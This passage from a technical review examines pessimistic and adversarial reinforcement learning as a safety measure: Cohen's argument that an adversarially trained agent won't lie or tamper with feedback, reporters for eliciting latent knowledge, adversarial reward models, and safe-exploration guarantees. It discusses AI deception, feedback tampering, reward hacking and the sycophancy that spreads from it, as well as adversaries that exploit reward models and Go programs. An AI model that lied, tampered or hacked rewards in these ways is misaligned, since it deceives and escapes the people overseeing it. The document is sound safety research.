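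Suppose the robot has driven the road 200 times and arrived on time 180 times. An on-time trip is worth 0.65 and a late one 0.15, so the road is worth 0.60. The adversary can predict more delays, but the fit gets worse as it does. With κ = 5, these are its main options:

| World-model | Extra loss (nats) | Value of the road | Value of the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ice holds | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
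| A, with 18% of road trips late | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| C: the ice breaks | 4.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C, with 12% of road trips late | 5.0 | 0.59 | 0 |

In one round, the robot trains in model A and learns to drive onto the ice. The adversary then switches to model C, which lowers the value of that plan to 0. The robot retrains and takes the road. This is the right choice, since the worst case is 0.56 for the road and 0 for the ice.

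The next round can undo it. The adversary now lowers the value of the road, most effectively by using all 5 nats on delays. That leaves none for model C, so the ice is worth 0.90 again and the robot goes back to it. If each side only responds to the other's latest move, they can repeat this cycle forever.

Random policies cause another problem, even when the search is exact. A policy that drives onto the ice on 3 percent of journeys has a worst case of about 0.57, higher than the 0.56 for always taking the road, because no model within the limit gives both choices their lowest value at once. The 2020 proof covers a plan whose next action is certain to cause the event, because only then is the plan worth 0. Trained policies usually choose their actions at random, so engineers would need to find a separate worst case for each action.

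The limit should also apply to total loss, not average loss. Here 5 nats in total is an average of 0.025 per trip. If engineers fixed the limit at that average, the road's worst case would stay at 0.56 however much evidence the robot gathered, and after 20,000 trips the adversary would have 500 nats available for far-fetched catastrophes.

### The case against lying and tampering

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Cohen's argument that a pessimistic agent won't lie has four steps:

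1. The designers provide training data in which every lie led to the minimum return.
2. A world-model in which lying always leads to the minimum return fits those data, so the adversary can choose it.
3. The adversary's training rewards low predictions, so it does choose that model.
4. The agent trains in that model and learns that lying never pays.

The argument is meant to work even if the most probable world-model predicts punishment only for lies that people can recognize. An ordinary agent that believed this model would learn to tell subtler lies. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback. The data may show that failed attempts at tampering were punished, and the most probable model may predict that successful attempts would go unpunished. The adversary can still choose a model that predicts punishment for both.

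Cohen adds that nothing is out of distribution for the agent's policy. The CoinRun agent failed because it met a situation its training had never included. An agent training in the adversary's model can try novel actions there, including lies too subtle for any human to have dealt with, and find that they are punished.

### Asking several reporters

Cohen applies the same idea to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. The designers train a reporter to answer whether the diamond is still there, using videos that people have labeled. They want a direct translator, which reports what the system's internal model represents, but they might get a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would think. If a thief fools the camera, the human simulator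 will say the diamond is still there. Training might not rule out the human simulator, because both reporters match the labels if people labeled every training video correctly.

Cohen's solution is to train many reporters and raise the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works if at least one is a direct translator, but ordinary training might produce only human simulators. So he also suggests training one reporter with a small extra loss for answering that the diamond is there. That reporter still has to match the labels, but the extra loss pushes it to report a theft wherever the labels don't determine the answer.

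The labels are also perfectly consistent with a useless reporter that flags a theft in every video recorded after today. Suppose this reporter takes 15 nats more to describe than the human simulator, and the direct translator takes 20 nats more. Any limit loose enough to admit the direct translator also admits the useless reporter, so the alarm would sound for every video after today. If the two figures were swapped, a limit of 17 nats would admit the direct translator and exclude the useless reporter. Cohen hopes that better training schemes will make bad reporters more complicated, but he doesn't estimate either figure. The case against lying depends on the same comparison, with "every report is punished from tomorrow" as the useless model.

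### Where the search can fail

The adversary can choose a punishing world only if its network can represent one. A model whose only input is the current state can't predict that a lie told last week ends all reward unless the state records the lie. To punish every lie, the adversary would also have to detect lies that people can't, and it may have no internal feature that tracks the truth, just as the CoinRun agent probably had none that tracked the coin.

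The data may not be as clean as the safety case assumes. Suppose they contain 50 lies, and the judges caught 47 and rewarded the other three. A model in which only caught lies are punished fits perfectly. A model in which all lies are punished can account for the three only as random lapses, so its loss is 11.3 nats higher even before any penalty for complexity. The designers could use only questions whose answers they know, but then the data can't distinguish punishing all false answers from punishing only those that someone can check.

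Even when a punishing world is within the limit, gradient descent may not reach it. The usual method simulates events in the current model and makes the bad ones more probable. If the model gives the ice a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking, there is a 90 percent chance that it never breaks in 1,000 simulated crossings. The adversary then has almost nothing to learn from, so it can end up depending on a lucky sample, much like an ensemble.

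Cohen's claim about novel actions also needs a qualification, because the agent can try any action in the adversary's model but may never try some of them. If it tries a certain kind of lie once in a million simulated episodes, 100,000 episodes have about a 10 percent chance of including one. If training never includes that lie, whether the policy tells it in reality depends on how its network generalizes, and the safety case was supposed to remove that dependence. The real world may also present situations that the adversary's model never generates.

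On the other hand, the agent's search and the adversary's search help each other. If the adversary overlooks some kind of lie, its model predicts high reward for that lie, so the agent tends to find it in training. Training then pushes the adversary to predict low reward for it. An ensemble trained once on fixed data isn't corrected in this way. The dangerous case is an action that neither search finds in training but that the agent takes anyway.

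### Adversarial training for robots

Training an agent against an adversary is an older idea than Cohen's proposal. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots while a second agent pushed them off balance. The two sides trained in turns, with one held fixed while the other learned. In four walking, hopping and swimming tasks, the robots earned more reward on average than robots trained without an adversary, even when nothing pushed them during the test.

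Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary could push and how hard, so it searched over forces rather than explanations of the world. They also warned that a robot can overfit to a fixed adversary, and that training becomes unstable if the adversary is too strong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that an adversarial game of this kind can be prohibitively hard to solve exactly with neural networks. *Keep on Going* (2025) warns that the adversary may stop improving, leaving the robot robust only to weak attacks.

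*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) came much closer to Cohen's algorithm by making the world-model itself the adversary. Its set of plausible models contains every model whose average squared distance from the best-fitting one, over the recorded situations, is below a limit. The adversary may predict anything in other situations, because they don't affect the average. In principle, it can therefore predict that the ice will break, but it can also predict disaster on every new street.

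The theory behind RAMBO comes from earlier work by Uehara and Sun. If the true world is in the model class, the exact solution does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, and its worst-case value is probably no higher than its true value. But Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to find the worst model in the set. Their program alternates between improving the policy and making the model more pessimistic, so it may never reach the exact solution.

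Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve the game properly. Their method, ROMBRL, accounts for how the adversary will respond to each change in the policy, including how that response changes at the edge of the fit limit. This should help with loops like the robot's. In a comparison on one walking task, simple alternation earned the least reward and the full method earned far more.

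They compared ROMBRL with RAMBO and with MOBILE, a strong method that penalizes disagreement in an ensemble. The scores below are averages over nine simulated tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The noise changes each movement by about 5 percent.

| | ROMBRL | RAMBO | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 92.8 | 82.7 | 95.9 |
| With noise | 93.4 | 66.0 | 85.3 |

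The improved adversary lost little performance in normal conditions and did much better with noise. It also had the smallest average error in three tests of controlling a simulated fusion reactor. These results suggest that solving the game better makes a large practical difference. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the disturbances in these tests were small and random.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the policy can fall short of another policy, but the theorem assumes an exact solution. Under suitable conditions, their updates reach a local equilibrium, where small changes to the adversary can't make things worse for the agent, but a very different model could still be much worse.

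With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is uninformative unless the fit limit is below 0.000025 nats per recorded step, because it exceeds the largest possible shortfall. This is true even if the data match the comparison policy perfectly. The limit must also be loose enough to include the true world. For continuous states, Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable limit exists when the data contain each state and action many times. That condition is unlikely to hold for a robot with precise joint measurements, which almost never returns to exactly the same state.

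*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies an agent that shares control of the world with an adversary, as when a car merges among aggressive drivers, and has to keep a safety score above a threshold. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in reward and average violation of the threshold both approach zero over many episodes. It also shows that the adversary that harms reward most may differ from the one that harms safety most. An adversary like Cohen's, which only lowers reward, might therefore miss a danger that has little effect on average reward.

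Their theorem assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the model's error bounds are correct, and that every episode starts from the same safe state. It therefore allows early violations and doesn't cover irreversible crashes. The bound also contains a factor Cᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. If all the smoothness constants are 1, then C is 6.9, and Cᴴ is about 250 million for ten steps.

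Ganguly and colleagues ran a program that replaces the model with an ensemble and the exact search with gradient steps. In a task where it had to balance a pole on a cart, the program earned nearly the maximum reward of 500 and stayed within its safety limit. A version without the safety constraint broke the limit after about 1,000 episodes and never came back within it. In a pendulum task, the constrained program earned less reward but again stayed within its limit.

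### Adversarially trained reward models

The same game is simpler for language models that give single answers, because the adversary only has to lower scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to fit human comparisons while giving the responses that best-of-N sampling selects a low score relative to ordinary responses. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses is the best this kind of policy can do for a given reward model, so the policy's side of the game has an exact solution and only the reward model needs gradient descent.

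They tested the method, PET, on summaries written by a model with 1 billion parameters. After training the reward model, they used it for reinforcement learning with and without the usual KL penalty. The table shows how often another language model preferred the resulting model's summary to a human one.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
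| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe overoptimization and the pessimistic one did not. This is strong evidence that an adversary can remove errors that a policy would otherwise exploit. But the best result was only slightly better than that of the ordinary reward model with the penalty. The policy also ended up 114 nats from its starting point, so its safety depended almost entirely on the reward model.

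The theorem for PET covers best-of-N sampling with an exact solution to the game, and it assumes that the true reward is in the model class. It doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that produced the 40.8 percent.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) reverse the roles by training a language model to attack a reward model. The language model learns to write responses that this reward model scores highly but a second one scores very low. They then add about 1,000 of these responses to the first reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, and retrain it.

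The attacks exposed errors in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the reward model. After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Language models could train on the retrained reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell.

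The method did as well as or better than ensembles that averaged their scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues also found a reason why such penalties can work poorly. Disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding bad responses than for ranking normal ones. The search takes about three times as much compute as standard training, and it still misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

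Two papers extend this work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training. Language models trained on the resulting reward models stayed closer to their starting points, and a language model judge preferred their answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" to exploit a reward model and an "Auditor" to detect the exploits, then lowers the reward for any response the Auditor flags. A Hacker trained only to cheat at coding tasks also became 22.5 percent more sycophantic, so training a model to exploit one area can also produce bad behavior that nobody was testing for.

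### New attackers and old defenses

When one adversary's attacks stop working, a different adversary may still find one that does. For example, the best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human, but researchers have trained adversaries that beat them with simple tricks. In the best-known trick, the adversary gets the program to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

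In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the ring trick, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a freshly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same trick, so the defended programs had not learned to handle the general form of a weakness they had trained against.

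Go should be an easy case, since the rules are exact and a program can play as many practice games as its computing budget allows. A world-model can be wrong in far more ways. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery robot's surroundings don't search for its weaknesses the way a Go opponent does. But training pushes the robot toward weaknesses in the adversary's model, since a dangerous action can look rewarding when the adversary misses the danger.

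## Which guarantees have carried over to systems that run?

Unlike a trained adversary, which has to discover what might go wrong, engineers who build robots often know in advance that a car may hit an obstacle or an arm may swing too fast. They can define such a harm as a cost and measure it at every step. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping its expected total cost per episode within a budget, d. Worst-case guarantees have come closest to working programs in this setting. Safe exploration requires the agent to stay within that budget in every episode, even while it is still learning.

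### A finite sample instead of the worst case

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot whose next state is an unknown function of its current state and action, plus random noise. Ideally, the program would check each policy against every function that fits the data, but this is intractable. Their method instead draws M functions from a Gaussian process, the kind of predictor Cohen had been using for pessimistic agents. It then looks for the most rewarding policy that stays within a slightly reduced budget under all M functions.

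The safety proof has three steps:

1. If M is large enough, at least one sampled function is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere.
2. An error of that size can change a policy's expected total cost by at most Δ = ζ·√v·T²·c/σ. Here v is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, c the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise.
3. The program requires a cost of at most d − Δ under every sampled function. One of them is close to the truth, so the true expected cost is at most d. Nobody needs to know which one it is.

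The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the budget holds in every episode and for the final policy, where δ is a small number that the engineers choose. It needs three conditions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The true dynamics differ from a known first guess by a function whose size and roughness, measured by a single number, stay below a known limit B.
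- At least one policy stays within the budget, with room to spare, in every world that this limit allows.

This proof requires a nearly true model instead of the catastrophe twin that Cohen and Hutter's proof requires, because the cost function already identifies the harm. An accurate forecast of where the car will go is therefore enough to reveal a collision.

### How many samples the proof needs

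The required number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−v(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where e^(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that one random draw stays within ζ of the first guess for one state variable. Suppose that probability is 0.7 percent, so φ(ζ) is 5, and take B = 2 and δ = 0.05. A robot with two state variables then needs about 3.6 million samples. One with seven needs about 6 × 10²¹.

Even these figures are optimistic, because ζ has to be tiny. With two state variables, 100 steps, a largest cost of 1, noise of 0.1 and 5 units of room in the budget, ζ must be below 0.000035. A random draw from a Gaussian process rarely comes that close to any given function. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, where they used 30.

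The theorem also limits only the expected cost, so a single run may exceed the budget. If sinking the delivery robot costs 1 and the budget is 0.001, the theorem allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking on every trip, and these risks add up. Engineers could lower the budget to one in a million, but the room in the budget can't exceed the budget, so ζ in the example above would have to fall below 7 × 10⁻¹², which would again increase the number of samples.

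### From Gaussian processes to a race car

The programs in the experiments differ from the one in the theorem.

| | Theorem | Simulated pendulum and cart | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gaussian process | Gaussian process | Neural networks |
| Number of models | Enough to satisfy the formula | 30 | 5 |
| Sampling | Whole functions, kept throughout learning | A new draw at every step | One prediction from each network |
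| Cost constraint | Solved exactly | A fixed penalty for going over | An approximate solver |
| Cost function | Known | Known | Learned |

In the simulations, the robot had to swing up a pendulum that was either alone or mounted on a moving cart. Across five random seeds, the program earned nearly the best possible reward and stayed within its budget in every episode. A version that checked the budget only under the average prediction exceeded it in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also tested the sampling that their theorem describes and found no violations, so the shortcut in the table doesn't seem to have mattered here.

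The race car was small and remote-controlled, and it had to drive around tires to a target. The program controlling it made 60 decisions per second and, to cope with delays, used a window of recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. The researchers switched to an ensemble because Gaussian processes become too slow with so many inputs and so much data. They first trained the ensemble on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then let it learn on the real car for 75 episodes, with three seeds.

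The car improved on the earlier policy and kept the kinetic energy it lost in collisions within a set limit throughout. The limit allowed light contact with the tires. A version that used only the average estimate of this loss lost more energy in collisions.

This is good evidence that checking several models separately is safer than checking their average, but it does not show the theorem working on hardware. Vignola and colleagues describe the ensemble version as a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems", because nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close to the true dynamics everywhere. In simulation, five networks were enough to keep the cart within its budget, and larger ensembles left a wider margin but earned slightly less reward.

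### Falling back on a safe policy

Keeping a cautious policy in reserve also avoids the worst-case search. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. At each step, its program, SOOPER, proposes an action and adds the cost so far in this episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

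Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4. It can take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5, for a total of 9, but not one with a future cost of 7, which would bring the total to 11. Because the robot checks this before it acts, it should hand over control while the cautious policy can still finish within the budget. The CoinRun agent usually asked for help too late.

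The cautious policy has the same role as Cohen and Hutter's mentor. SOOPER improves on their approach by estimating, before each new action, the cost that policy would incur from the resulting situation, rather than assuming that the policy can cope with whatever the agent has done.

The program computes the pessimistic estimate by simulating the average model and adding a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the true worst case. The error bound that was an assumption in MOPO's theory comes from smoothness here. If the dynamics can't change abruptly, measurements at one point limit the possible error at nearby points.

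Under the theorem, the budget holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes Gaussian noise and known limits on how abruptly the dynamics, reward and cost can change. The model must also be calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within its error margins for all states and actions at once. Finally, the cautious policy must be safe in every world consistent with the initial model.

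The penalty in the proof is severe. It equals the model's uncertainty multiplied by

C·γ/(1 − γ)·(1 + √v)·b/σ

where C is a constant at least as large as the largest cost per step, γ is the discount factor and b is the width of the error margins in units of the model's stated uncertainty. If C is 1, γ is 0.99, v is 7, b is 2 and σ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 7,200. With a budget of 10, the robot would then leave its cautious policy only if the model's typical uncertainty along the way were below about 0.000014. Until it had a model that good, it would be safe but would not try anything new.

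As with the sampling method, the program that ran uses an ensemble, measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, and also learns the reward and cost functions. The theorem would apply to this program only if that standard deviation gave valid error margins everywhere, and the ensemble Singh tested fell far short of that.

Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies for five simulated tasks under slightly wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning under the true dynamics. It stayed within the budget in all five tasks, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. It also controlled the cart and pendulum safely from camera images. It roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy on the same kind of race car, over five seeds, while staying within its budget.

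### Measuring how often the proof's condition holds

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a budget check to an agent whose network is fixed after training. The agent adapts to a new task only by taking the record of its earlier attempts as input.

Four learned critics predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the program uses the highest of the four predictions. If that prediction exceeds the remaining budget, the program makes the action less likely but doesn't rule it out. An action predicted to overspend by 3 keeps e⁻³, or about 5 percent, of its weight.

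The theorem says that the margin at the next step is at least the present margin minus two errors. One comes from the model's prediction of the next state. The other is zero whenever the critics satisfy this inequality:

predicted cost now ≥ actual cost of this step + lowest predicted cost from the next state

Kwon and colleagues describe using the highest prediction as a "deployment-time heuristic" for reducing the second error. They measured how often a closely related inequality, which also includes discounting, held in unfamiliar tasks.

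| Task | Highest of four critics | Average of four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Simple robot with hidden obstacles | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| Car with hidden obstacles | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Two-legged runner | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Four-legged walker | 89.9% | 88.6% |

Pessimism made the inequality hold less often in two of the five tasks. This can happen because taking the highest prediction raises both sides.

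If the condition holds at about 90 percent of steps, an episode of 100 steps has about ten violations, and the bound for the whole episode adds up their sizes. The bound also adds a term whenever the agent doesn't choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. Kwon and colleagues therefore don't claim to certify the safety of the running agent. Few papers on pessimistic ensembles measure how often the condition behind their theorem fails, so these figures are useful even though discouraging.

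The average results were better than the theory would suggest. In the grid task, the check raised the average reward from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. In two of the other tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than the unshielded agent for the first episode or two. When the researchers varied the budget, most violations occurred with the near-zero budgets that designers would choose to guard against a catastrophe, because even a small error was then enough to exceed the limit.

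### When the critics are too cautious

For the two-legged runner, the check cut average cost by 81 percent but also cut reward by 39 percent. The runner's model had the largest prediction error of the five, which Kwon and colleagues say is a likely explanation.

Critics can become too cautious simply because they learn from one another's highest predictions. Suppose two critics make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher of their predictions is too high by 0.056 on average. If each critic's training target includes that higher prediction for the next step, the excess builds up at every step and reaches about 5.6 with a discount factor of 0.99. The budgets in the runner's task ranged from 0 to 5, so an excess of that size would make every action look over budget.

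Kwon and colleagues' program sets a looser limit than their theorem does, because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the predicted cost. An action therefore keeps its full weight even when it is predicted to exceed the remaining budget by 25% or 50%, respectively. The looser limit can correct for critics that overestimate cost, but when the critics are accurate, it allows the agent to exceed its actual budget.

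A stricter check doesn't reliably help either. When the researchers ruled out every action with a negative margin, the runner earned more reward but also incurred more cost. They suggest that small errors can move an action across a strict limit.

The other two methods become less cautious by collecting data. Vignola and colleagues require each new policy to visit situations where the model is uncertain enough for new data to improve it. Learning stops when no safe policy meets that requirement. They prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is nearly as good as any that could have been reached through a continuous series of safe policies. The robot never finds a better route if every gradual change from its usual road to that route passes through a policy that breaks the budget.

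SOOPER plans in simulated episodes, each of which ends when the cautious policy would take over. The planner then receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn, which discourages relying on it and rewards finding actions that are both safe and better. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy approaches zero, provided the dynamics are regular enough to learn quickly.

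### Certifying a finished program

Engineers who can't prove that a program is safe can still test it after training. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if engineers see no failures in n trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This "rule of three" doesn't require a world-model, a smoothness assumption or knowledge of how the program works.

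To show that the failure rate is at most one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If each delivery takes 20 minutes, the trials would take one robot a million hours, or 114 years, and a hundred robots about 14 months. If one trial fails, testers need about 4.7 million in total. Even a robot that fails once in ten million deliveries has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in the first three million.

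The published experiments are far smaller. Vignola and colleagues evaluated each policy on five runs in their comparison of sampling methods. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. Wendl and colleagues generally used 128 simulated runs, which, if none failed, would be compatible with a rate as high as 2.3 percent. Both teams were estimating average cost, and they used enough runs for that, but too few to detect rare disasters.

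The rule of three also assumes that the engineers chose the program before the trials. If they test 1,000 candidate programs on the same trials and keep one that never failed, it may have passed by luck. They must then replace 3/n with ln(1,000/0.05)/n, or about 9.9/n, so the one-in-a-million claim needs about 9.9 million trials.

Scenario optimization deals with this problem more generally. The designers draw random scenarios, such as different loads, road surfaces or winds, and choose a policy that meets the safety limits in all of them. The theory then bounds the probability that the policy will fail in a new scenario from the same distribution. Vignola and colleagues point out that this bound doesn't certify the policy for one particular world that might not come from that distribution. Their own theorem treats the true dynamics as fixed and unknown, so it needs the limit on roughness.

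A bound from trials stops applying when conditions change, because the trials no longer represent what the program will face. Suppose the delivery robot completes three million trips in summer. In winter, one trip in a thousand leads to a frozen lake, where the robot might always sink. Its failure rate could then be one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the certified limit but consistent with the summer trials. Software updates have a similar effect, as does continued learning, because both change the program that was tested. The catastrophe twin is an extreme case, since no number of trials can rule it out.

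### What the general agent lacks

The most important advantage of these robots is an explicit cost function. The car's designers could measure the energy of a collision, and the program could predict it. Neither theorem limits a harm that is missing from the cost function. If the car could reach its target faster by driving over someone's foot, and the sensors recorded only contact with tires, the car would break the foot and still stay within its cost budget. Cohen and Hutter's agent is meant to avoid unlisted harms like this one.

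Smooth dynamics allow these programs to draw conclusions about actions they haven't tried. A car that turns slightly more sharply usually ends up in a slightly different place, but ice may hold a 50 kg robot and break under a 51 kg one. Engineers can allow for more abrupt changes by raising the limit B, but raising it from 2 to 10 in the earlier example increases the samples required from 3.6 million to about 2 × 10⁴⁸. They also have to set the limit correctly in advance, because the robot can't safely learn it by trial and error.

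Both methods also need a starting point known to be safe. For a race car, a slow policy from a simulator is a reasonable candidate, and a test track is a good place to test it. An agent that manages a company or writes software has no obvious equivalent. Doing nothing may be harmful, and a simulator good enough to certify a cautious policy would have to model how people respond to it. A human mentor could provide a safe starting point, but a limit on roughness doesn't describe what a human will do next.

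Finally, both theorems assume that learning happens in episodes and that the robot is returned to a fresh starting position after each one. Both teams name learning without resets as an open problem. A researcher can put a toy car back on the track after it hits a tire, but an agent acting in the wider world has to continue from wherever its last action left it.

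## What if the true world is not among the models?

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem assumes that one of the agent's world-models describes the real world exactly. They point out that a large enough class, such as every model a program can approximate, makes this assumption harmless. But no computer can run an agent with that class, and a class small enough to run will almost certainly lack an exact model of the real world.

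Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the foundations of AI safety, gave a general reason on the podcast AXRP (2021) why the true world would not be among an agent's models. An agent has to do calculations with all its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent, so an exact model of the world is too hard to compute to be one of those hypotheses.

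### Where the proof needs the truth

The 2020 proof ties the catastrophe twin's weight to the true environment's weight. It then shows that the true environment's weight is unlikely to fall far, because the inverse of that weight behaves like a fair bet.

In the earlier example, one model gave a dry morning a probability of 0.8, another gave it 0.4, and each had a weight of 0.5. If the true probability is 0.8, the first model's expected inverse weight stays at 2. If it is 0.7, the expected inverse weight rises to 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.25. Because of this increase, Doob's inequality no longer gives a lower bound on the first model's weight, even though that model is still much closer to the truth than the other.

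When every model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* states for independent observations. That divergence measures errors about the data the agent collects, which may have nothing to do with the danger.

Suppose the delivery robot has two models, each with a prior weight of 0.5.

| | Road trips that arrive on time | The ice |
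|---|---|---|
| Real world | 80% | breaks |
| Model A | 78% | holds |
| Model C | 85% | breaks |

Both models are slightly wrong about the road, but model A is closer. If 80 percent of trips arrive on time, each trip raises the log of the ratio of A's weight to C's by about 0.0078. After about 675 trips, model C's weight falls below 0.005, and a robot with β = 0.995 stops considering it. With β = 0.99999999, this takes about 2,350 trips. The robot then drives onto the ice, even though it has learned only that traffic is a little worse than model C predicted.

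Adding the true model would fix this, and so would adding a twin of model A in which 78 percent of trips are still on time but the ice breaks. No trip along the road could change the ratio of the twins' weights. Cohen and Hutter's class contains such twins for all its models, so the agent might stay safe even if the real world were too complex for the class. Their proof doesn't establish this, because the weight could keep moving to models whose twins have smaller and smaller shares. Golden Handcuffs avoids this problem by counting the twins of all models together.

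Engineers who train a few neural networks don't get this protection, because ordinary training doesn't give each network a twin.

### Models that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, takes another approach to non-realizable environments, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls them. Its hypotheses don't have to describe the whole world.

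*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) analyzes a version in which a model gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single distribution. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Nature may pick any distribution from the set in each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. An action's value under the model is its lowest expected reward over the set, and the best action is the one with the highest value.

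For example, the robot could have a partial model in which at least 75 percent of road trips arrive on time and anything may happen on the ice. This model is true in the world of the table, even though both complete models are false. If an on-time trip is worth 0.65 and a late one 0.15, the worst case is 0.525 for the road and 0 for the ice, so the robot takes the road.

The agent doesn't know in advance which partial models are true. Appel and Kosoy measure its regret against each true model as the number of rounds times that model's best worst-case value, minus the agent's expected total reward. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the robot's average reward will eventually be at least about 0.525, however the traffic varies within the limit. If several partial models are true, the guarantee is set by the one with the highest best worst-case value.

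This helps with incomplete knowledge, but not with irreversible mistakes. Suppose the class also contains a model in which the ice always holds and a crossing is worth 0.90. To have low regret in that world, the robot must learn that the ice holds, which may require crossing it. If the ice breaks and the robot is lost for good, no later trip arrives on time. The statement about 75 percent of road trips is then false, so the guarantee based on it no longer applies.

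Kosoy and Cohen discussed this difference online after noticing that both their agents maximize a minimum. Kosoy thought that Cohen uses pessimism to avoid traps but assumes realizability, while infra-Bayesianism deals with nonrealizability and is largely separate from the problem of traps. Cohen agreed that they had used similar objects to prove very different things. Kosoy thought there might be a way to merge the two approaches. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also treats traps as a large open problem that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve.

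Kosoy had also worked separately on traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 result of hers for an agent that faces traps and has an expert mentor, but it assumes a finite set of models that contains the truth. A real agent needs protection from traps when all its complete models are wrong, and neither line of work provides that.

### What the regret bounds cost

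The first regret bounds covered simple repeated choices. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each with an unknown set of distributions. She gave an algorithm with an upper bound on its regret when the sets have a suitable linear structure, and proved lower bounds for some special cases.

Appel and Kosoy extended this to a general theory that also covers episodic reinforcement learning. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, they bound the regret at about H√(S³AT), leaving out constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound was about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Under the new bound, halving the average regret takes four times as many episodes instead of eight. But with 100 states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the new bound becomes smaller only after about 200 million episodes.

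Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether a fast algorithm could achieve regret that grows with √T. A fast algorithm exists if the agent can see which option nature chose each time, but they consider that assumption unnatural for their purposes. For example, a robot sees that it arrived late, but not which probability of delay applied that day. For the bandit case, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) requires a solution to run in time polynomial in the number of rounds and the length of the problem's description, with regret that grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to a fixed power below 1.

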